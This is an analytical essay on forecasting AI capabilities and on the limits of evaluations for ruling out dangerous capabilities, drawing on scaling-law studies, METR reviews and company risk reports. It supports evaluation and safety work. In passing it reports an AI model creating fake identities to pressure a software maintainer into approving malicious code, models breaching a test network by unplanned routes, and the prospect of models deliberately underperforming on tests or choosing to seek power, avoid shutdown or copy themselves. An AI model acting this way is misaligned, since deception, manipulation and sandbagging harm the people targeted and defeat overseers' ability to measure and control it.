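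A forecaster could add a bend to the equation and estimate it from the same five scores, but the interval at x = 8 would then grow from ±5.6 to ±31 points. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better but is nearly useless. Thermometrists don't face this choice above the silver point because Planck's law gives them the curve. AI forecasters have looked for a substitute for Planck's law in the regularities of training.

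### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error is called the loss. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This relation, called a scaling law, is the best-tested regularity in the field, but loss itself is not the concern. Forecasting a benchmark score requires a second relation, from loss or computing power to performance on the task.

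Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to find that relation without training any models. A developer usually releases only three to five sizes of a model, too few for a good fit, and different developers get different results from the same amount of computing. Ruan and his co-authors therefore assumed that all models share a few underlying capabilities S, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power C into S:

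S = θ ln C + ν

ln(E/(1 − E)) = βS + α

Here E is the error rate on the task of interest. The values of θ and ν are specific to each model family, while α and β are the same for all families. To estimate S, the researchers took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that varied most between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the main combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

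The researchers tested the method on models stronger than those they had fitted it to. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps with tools. They also fitted curves to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and predicted larger models' results on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. Both predictions were accurate. These tests are much better evidence than a random split of the data, although GPT-4 and the other larger models already existed when the researchers designed the method. They also registered their curves in advance so that the predictions could be checked against later models.

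Performance on other tasks has been harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how performance changed as loss fell. On 18 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

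The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a conclusion. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one training dataset looked better than another when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code. Two research projects used the same test of common sense, but one found a clean trend and the other found scores that went up and down. The projects had formatted the test differently, for example in the number of answer choices.

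On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other project, whose models covered a wider range. Using more varied models fixes this calibration problem. Many of the models were also tiny by current standards (the largest in one project had a billion parameters), so the 39% is not an estimate of how often forecasts fail for the strongest models. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make such forecasts routine. Until then, they say, anyone who uses a scaling law has to check it in their own setting.

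*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss does predict capability when models are trained on the same data. In experiments that it cites, such models had the same capabilities at the same loss, even when they differed in size, architecture and the way they split text into pieces. A developer can meet this condition when training small versions of a planned model, but an outside forecaster who compares this year's models with last year's usually can't, because the training data will have changed.

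### Are sudden jumps real?

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some tasks small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. They called such abilities emergent. If emergence is common, a dangerous ability could appear with no warning in the scores of weaker models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task.

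Their argument is clearest for a multi-step task that counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a ten-step task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
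| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The first column can improve steadily for years while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who scored each step separately would have expected that rise.

This explains only some of the jumps. Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve once enough models fill in the gaps. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics, and *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

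When a safety decision depends on whether an attack will work, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never complete an attack that needs 50 correct steps in a row. Scoring each step makes the forecast possible, but small errors in the per-step forecast grow when the success rates are multiplied. If researchers forecast a success rate of 95% per step and could be wrong by two points either way, the chance of completing 50 steps is anywhere from 3% to 22%. The multiplication also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole attack fail. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do much better, and single-step scores may not measure that skill at all.

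### Forecasts that met the released models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from computing power or release date, using an S-curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either the main combination of benchmark scores that Ruan and his co-authors had used, or Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

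The researchers backtested each method by fitting it to the models released by a given date and checking its predictions on later ones. They used 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
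| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Few models counted as the best of their period, so the differences between methods are uncertain. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and co-authors predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly every leading model. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and that models with only simple tools would solve 54%.

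The best score around that date was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high, well within the error that the backtest had suggested. Part of the error probably arose because the forecast curve levels off at 100%, whereas OpenAI's later audit implies that a model that hadn't seen the answers would stop near 84%. The researchers had warned that the forecast might instead be too low, because their method ignored gains from letting models reason longer.

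The forecast for the best systems on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, was 66%. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February 2026, but it had 30 attempts at each challenge, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecast was too low. Even a single model's score varies with elicitation, the prompting and tools used to bring out its best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point difference is three times the typical forecasting error.

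Some other forecasts were too high and others too low. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from spring 2025, predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the commenter Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score had risen from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the predicted increase. Another commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, although GPT-5 had only just reached 25 minutes. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was at about 70 minutes.

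METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, turned out to be too slow. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four successive leading models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were one to three months ahead of it.

By November 2026 commentators disagreed about whether *AI 2027* had been too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz reads METR's study of Anthropic as putting the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Both could be right, since the speed of research and the length of task a model completes at work are different quantities, and a forecast is hard to prove wrong unless it says exactly what will be measured and how.

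METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, which is also a reason to distrust any forecast that starts from a date. A line fitted to the period before October 2025 would have been about a year behind by October 2026. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. If that is right, the models being forecast are themselves changing the rate of progress.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

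A test can also miss a danger because it includes too few queries. A developer might try 1,000 queries before release, while customers send billions a day, so a failure that occurs on only one query in 100,000 will probably not appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures before anyone has seen one.

These predictions use the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that gets a refusal 999 times may get dangerous instructions the thousandth time. The fraction of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can use p to measure how close a query came to producing that behaviour, which they can't learn from a single refusal.

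Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a large deployment will include more extreme ones than the test did. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, deals with this situation. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and his colleagues' method assumes the shape called Gumbel. It converts each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

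ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

This is a straight line with two constants, a and b. The researchers fit them to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. For example, if one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%, the line predicts a p of 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude without the usual refusals. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the probabilities instead of only the top ten. In a second experiment, they forecast how often different standing instructions, such as "you are a health assistant", would lead a model to choose a misaligned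 answer to a multiple-choice question. Such answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a particular harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
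| Chance of at least one such answer in the whole deployment | 20 | 320 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Those forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The probabilities were also mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. When the researchers counted any answer with useful instructions, instead of one particular wording, the average error for the highest p fell to a factor of 1.5.

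The direction of the errors matters for safety. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. A developer who used the log-normal curve would usually have underestimated the risk, even though the curve is built to fit most of the queries reasonably well. This is another example of model-form error, and it occurs in the tail, the part of the curve that matters most.

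Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they forecast, while real attackers change their approach when something fails.

The method's main limitation is that it extrapolates to more queries, not to more capable models. The constants a and b describe one model, so a stronger model needs its own test and fit. This is partly an advantage, because the forecast doesn't depend on weaker models. A developer could fit a and b for five successive models and extrapolate both to the sixth, but this would bring back all the problems of extrapolating a line from five points.

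### Whether test writers can keep pace

If forecasts are unreliable, the alternative is to test each new model directly on tasks that are hard enough for it. METR's experience is the best evidence on whether this is feasible. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It caught up by presenting results from longer tasks on 20 November, but for half a year it had no reliable figure for the strongest models. Horizons double in about 3.6 months, so the best models' horizons had doubled nearly twice in that time.

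Longer tasks also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR employee's personal post, estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. In 2024, academics were shocked that GPQA, the graduate-level science test, cost on the order of a hundred thousand dollars.

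If tasks had to get longer as fast as time horizons do, the cost of timing the same number of people on the same number of tasks would grow tenfold a year, to $10 million and then $100 million. A large AI company could pay $10 million, and perhaps $100 million.

More money doesn't let a person finish a task sooner, though. Models double their time horizon in 3.6 months, and a person works about 600 hours in that time. Once tasks take longer than 600 hours, the horizon doubles before anyone has finished one, however many people work in parallel. MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR built with Epoch AI, seems to have been partly saturated while still in development.

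Test writers who hurry may also change what their test measures. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had updated its task pool without rigid selection criteria, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. It thought the better suite was worth that change.

A comment on the METR employee's post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, instead of paying people to solve the tasks first. Each problem can be used only once, because its solution may end up in later models' training data, so the commenter suggests giving a fresh batch to several generations of models on the same day. This would allow the models to be compared with one another without any human timings, but it wouldn't measure how hard the problems are for people. It also works best in mathematics, where others can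 check a solution.

The same post predicts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. It considers trials with human participants, expert surveys and outside auditors as replacements, and finds problems with all of them. The prediction assumes that progress continues at its current rate and that test writers don't start far enough ahead. If a benchmark takes a year to develop, its writers would have to aim at tasks ten times as long as the best models can do now, and they would have no model they could use to check whether the tasks worked.

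### Evaluations designed by AI

When evaluators are short of time, an obvious response is to give the work to AI, and models already do much of the routine part. Claude wrote the queries, standing instructions and multiple-choice questions for Jones and his colleagues' experiments, which would have been tedious for people to write. The researchers still decided what to test and what counted as a failure.

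METR tested whether models can make that sort of decision by having them design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet according to Newsroom America, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps the bar is competent work, and specialists would only use a design that is better than that.

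Two verbal grades, "clearly below" and "borderline above", are too little evidence to predict that models will design good evaluations within another year. They are even less evidence than five scores, and nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where success is hard to verify.

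Even if a model designed excellent tasks, people would still have to spend 3,200 hours completing them, which is the main expense in METR's method. A model could estimate the human times instead, but evaluators would need to check its estimates against measured times, and the longest tasks have the fewest of these. A model might also leave out problems that it does not predict it could fail, or that it has no method for solving, and a successor trained on similar data could have the same gaps.

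METR's researchers could check an AI-designed evaluation without relying only on their own opinion by running it on a dozen older models, whose abilities they already know from other tests, and seeing whether it ranks them correctly. If it did, they would have calibrated it up to the strongest of those models, but would still need a harder reference point for the next model.

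## Ruling out dangerous capabilities in stronger models

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer usually concludes that the model lacks the capability and doesn't need the safeguards against it. This rule-out argument depends on several assumptions that the score can't establish, and they are easier to defend for a weak model than for a strong one.

### What the argument assumes

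*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions behind such arguments, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Most of these assumptions, along with an added requirement that the test can still distinguish capable models from incapable ones, fit into four premises.

- Necessity: any model that could cause the harm could also do the proxy task, the harmless exercise that stands in for it.
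- Elicitation: the testers got as much out of the model as anyone who wanted to cause harm could.
- Response: at this level of ability, models with the capability still get different results from models without it.
- Margin: neither an improved version of the model nor a successor will gain the capability before the next test.

The necessity, elicitation and response premises support a conclusion about the tested model, and the margin premise extends that conclusion to untested models.

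How strongly a failed test counts against a model having a dangerous capability also depends on how likely people thought the capability was before the test. Suppose they give a weak model a 10% chance of having it, and the test misses 5% of models that do. If models without the capability always fail, the chance after a failure is 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. For a much stronger model, they might start at 50%, and the test might miss half of the capable models because those models can cause the harm in ways the test doesn't cover. A failure would then leave about a 33% chance that the model has the capability.

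### Other routes to the same harm

Suppose a test requires a model to write code that exploits a known software flaw. A weak model that fails probably can't break into a company's network either, because it has no better method. A stronger model might trick an employee into giving it a password, or get malicious code into a program that the company installs, so its failure on the test would be much weaker evidence that it can't break in.

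Bot Mutiny reports that, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. Two OpenAI models found a way into AISI's Zero Energy network that its designers had missed, and testers will probably miss some routes in the outside world too.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to justify necessity for misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which may find methods that no person would think of.

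*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 as its main example of how elicitation affects results. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several. It would therefore have been wrong to rule out the capability based on the 5% score.

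To rule out misuse, testers only have to draw more dangerous capability out of the model than attackers could. They can use a version without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, which outsiders can't do unless the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it. Ruling out misuse therefore depends partly on the developer's computer security.

If testers are worried that the model will act on its own, they have to find everything it can do. Fine-tuning helps when they have examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but it can't reveal a new kind of attack that nobody has examples of. A strong model might also deliberately underperform on the tests, which a weak one could hardly plan to do.

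The argument for ruling out a dangerous capability assumes that test scores respond to differences in capability, which fails at both ends of a test's range. The argument no longer applies to a model that solves every task, and a zero on a test that no model has ever passed gives it little support.

To support the margin premise, developers look for precursors, which are easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that another factor, such as a better training method, could produce both skills at once. The dangerous skill could also follow the precursor before the next test. New tools can improve a model that has already passed its review, and a powerful misaligned model could do damage inside the company before anyone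 runs the final tests.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. This is right if an upper bound has to be certain, but no measurement is certain. A model that fails the simplest steps of a task after months of serious effort by good testers is very unlikely to complete the whole task soon afterwards. Their argument is much stronger for a model that only just fails, since a better prompt or a few worked examples may be enough for it to succeed.

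### How sparse tests underestimate danger

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the problem of missing tests mathematically. It assumes that danger can be ranked on a single scale, y, and that a model's true level is yₜ. The test sensitivity r(y) describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. For a thin slice of width du at level u, below yₜ, the tests have a chance r(u)du of detecting that the model reaches it. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects.

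For the estimate to be no higher than some level y, the tests must miss every slice between y and yₜ. The chance of missing one slice is 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these chances together gives

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The estimate can be too low but never too high, because the formula assumes that a model fails every test above its true level. In practice, a model could pass one of those tests by memorising the answers or cheating, but Bova and colleagues leave out these false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable.

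If the sensitivity is k everywhere, the average shortfall is (1 − exp(−k yₜ))/k, which soon settles at about 1/k. With k = 2 the estimate is half a unit too low on average, and with k = 0.5 it is two units too low. People who know k can correct for a steady error like this, so it does limited harm.

The error grows when there are fewer tests near the frontier. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 up to level 6 but only 0.1 above it, because nobody has had time to write harder tests. When the true level is 10, the chance of having noticed that the model passed level 7 is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 3), or 26%. The table gives the other results.

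| True level | Average estimate | Shortfall | Chance of noticing that the model passed level 5 | Chance of noticing that it passed level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | not passed | not passed |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 86% | not passed |
| 8 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 91% | 26% |

Between levels 6 and 10, the true danger rises by four units, but the average estimate rises by 0.9. Someone who saw only the estimates would think the danger had nearly levelled off.

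A threshold at level 5 does well here because there are good tests just above it. Developers tend to write tests for models that are about to reach a threshold, but the formula shows that tests slightly beyond the threshold catch a late crossing. Writing only very hard tests also fails, because the estimate then stays far too low until models reach the level of those tests. Bova and colleagues recommend a balance between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

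They also assume that a new model will usually get the same result on an old test as the old model did. Only tests whose difficulty falls between the old model's level and the new one's add information, so a suite with no tests in that range can produce the same reassuring result year after year.

The formula overstates how well sparse tests work because it treats misses in different slices as independent, when weak elicitation would affect every test at once. If there is a 10% chance that the testers' setup is too poor to reveal anything, the chance of missing the danger can't fall below 10%, however many tests they add. A single scale of danger also doesn't account for a model that causes the harm in another way.

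Nobody has measured r(y) for a real test suite. Measuring it would require models whose true danger is known at each level, and no such models exist near the frontier. The formula can therefore help evaluators decide where to add tests, but they can't use it to correct a real result.

### When company tests stopped ruling things out

In 2025 the largest developers reached the point where they could no longer clearly rule out dangerous capabilities in their new models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, without having established that the model needed it. The company said it could not clearly rule out the relevant risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had been able to for every earlier model. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with such weapons.

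OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could and added monitoring for dangerous biology requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the level it considers critical. Google responded by testing more often and bringing forward its work on safeguards.

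Some of the replacement evidence was about the testing process. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that their measurements weren't misleading. This supports the elicitation premise, though METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models became rapidly more capable.

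To assess whether its models could automate research, Anthropic moved from task scores to staff opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the case for Opus 4.6 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, namely internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of 16 employees. In the original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response, 6% of the total, as a negative one. METR also raised the larger problem that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace any researcher, and the survey question about replacement would not show this.

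Survey results also depend on the wording. In a METR (2026) survey about the use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. A developer using a survey to decide whether research has doubled in speed could get a different answer depending on which question it asked.

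The next model passed the remaining tasks. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every task in the automated-research suite. In one task, Mythos Preview made a small program called a kernel run 399 times as fast. Opus 4.5 had made it 252 times as fast, and the newer Opus 4.6 only 190 times.

Models could still score higher on the kernel task, so the test had no ceiling in the usual sense, but it no longer had a score below which Anthropic could confidently say that a model was not a substitute for its researchers. The order of the two Opus models also suggests that the task measures general research ability poorly. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its research staff, especially senior staff, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

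By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low.

In biology, Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models have reached CB-1 (help with making a known weapon) and argues only that they fall short of CB-2 (replacing rare experts). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters as the model's skills grew, accepting that the filters would block some harmless requests.

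### Carrying a verdict to the next model

Nobody can run months of expert trials on every new model, so developers and regulators use rules to apply old results to new models. Some of these rules stay within the tested range, while others go beyond it.

A safety margin always involves extrapolation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous one. Because the buffer was larger than the testing interval, a test should have come in time. This assumed that, even among models that didn't exist yet, no sixfold increase could take a model from failing the warning tests to being dangerous.

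Retesting at fixed times also requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold in six months. If progress then becomes twice as fast, they grow tenfold in six months, and a safety margin set for the old pace lasts half as long.

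The margin also has to cover measurement error. Product-testing laboratories call this part a guard band. They reject items slightly inside the legal limit because the true value may be outside it. The uncertainty budget for Opus 4.6 had a factor of 3.9 in each direction. Multiplying this by 3.2, for six months of progress, gives a margin of a factor of about 12. If a 40-hour horizon were dangerous, the safeguards would have to begin at about 3.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 4.9 hours, would already have been past that point. Full margins are burdensome, and better measurements would make them much smaller.

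The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, asks for less testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have already gone through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the models, for instance in design or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

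When the benchmarks work, this is interpolation, because someone has already assessed a model at least as capable. The Code also allows a short extrapolation, since it disregards small improvements that don't materially raise the risk. But the score criterion becomes nearly meaningless once benchmarks saturate. Two models that both score above 98% can differ greatly in ability, even though the gap between their scores is well within the margin of error. The criterion therefore depends heavily on the requirement that benchmarks be up to date.

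Companies make similar comparisons for models slightly stronger than the reference. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. On automated research, it was "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1. This short extrapolation is reasonable because Anthropic identified specific weaknesses and checked that they remained.

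Small capability gains can add up unnoticed if a developer compares each new model only with its immediate predecessor. Suppose each model scores two points higher than the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the developer calls each difference modest. After five releases, the newest model is ten points above the one that had the full assessment, a gap that corresponds to two doublings of METR's time horizon at the index's original rate. Comparing every model with the last fully assessed one avoids this problem.

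Anthropic has also extended alignment results in this way. Its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 argued that the assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. Its February 2026 report had an appendix on Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, which Anthropic used to support its trust in automated evaluation and monitoring. Stating a scope is good practice, but the part covering models stronger than Opus 4.1 was an extrapolation when Anthropic wrote it.

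### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

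In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

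The uncertainty around the reading of 1.97 was large, so the true value could have been on either side of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

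A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on METR's wider assessment, published on 5 November. They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing, computing power and the use of AI. They estimated a doubling in the rate of progress on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny reports their guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

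This is stronger evidence than a staff survey, because METR could compare several kinds of internal data. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check how METR chose between them. The best public evidence is the growth in Anthropic's capability index. The 95% interval for the growth rate is 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.05, almost exactly the threshold.

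A guard band would have avoided the argument about 1.97. The interval extends by a factor of about 1.4 either side of its middle, so a company would need a reading under about 1.5 to be confident of being below 2. Mowshowitz says the September system card for Opus 5.5 already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. At that time, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

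On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

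Allowing for expectations makes sense when measurements arrive late. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. An earlier version of the filing warned that the company might not recognise an acceleration until after it had occurred, and on 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened.

Anthropic was again extrapolating, but toward caution. A developer that wrongly forecasts that a model will stay harmless leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, while one that wrongly forecasts an acceleration takes precautions it didn't need. An uncertain forecast can therefore be good enough to trigger safeguards even when it is far too weak to justify leaving them out.

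The precautions in this case are moderate. Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and better searches for ways around its safeguards. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

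### Precaution or measurement

The case for precautionary thresholds is that safeguards usually cost much less than the harm they prevent. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth having when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the safeguard is worth having at any probability above 1%. In the earlier calculation, the weak model had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous after failing its test and the strong model had a 33% chance, so only the strong model needs the safeguard. Its developer doesn't need to find out whether the true chance is 10% or 50%, because both are above 1%.

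Critics object that a company can interpret a threshold however it wants if the threshold has no measurement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously risky without technically crossing a threshold. In his view, they should honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

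Bova and colleagues describe a related danger, that developers dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then work to justify the dismissal. The follow-up questions to the five employees who gave less reassuring answers about Opus 4.6 may have been honestly meant to clear up misunderstandings. But as far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody questioned the 11 who gave the most reassuring answer in the same way, so the procedure could only make the result more reassuring.

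The November announcement is open to the same criticism from the other side. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions covered forecasts for future models. If progress slows next year, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong. If Anthropic published even a range and a date, or lodged them with METR until they were no longer sensitive, people could later check the judgement.

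Barnett and Thiergart go much further. They want regulators to require a published list of the assumptions behind each safety claim, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development if these are inadequate. They say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI, so in practice the proposal would stop work on the strongest models. The list would be useful even without the threat of a stop, because a developer who has to write down why a proxy is necessary for the harm may notice that a stronger model could cause the harm without it.

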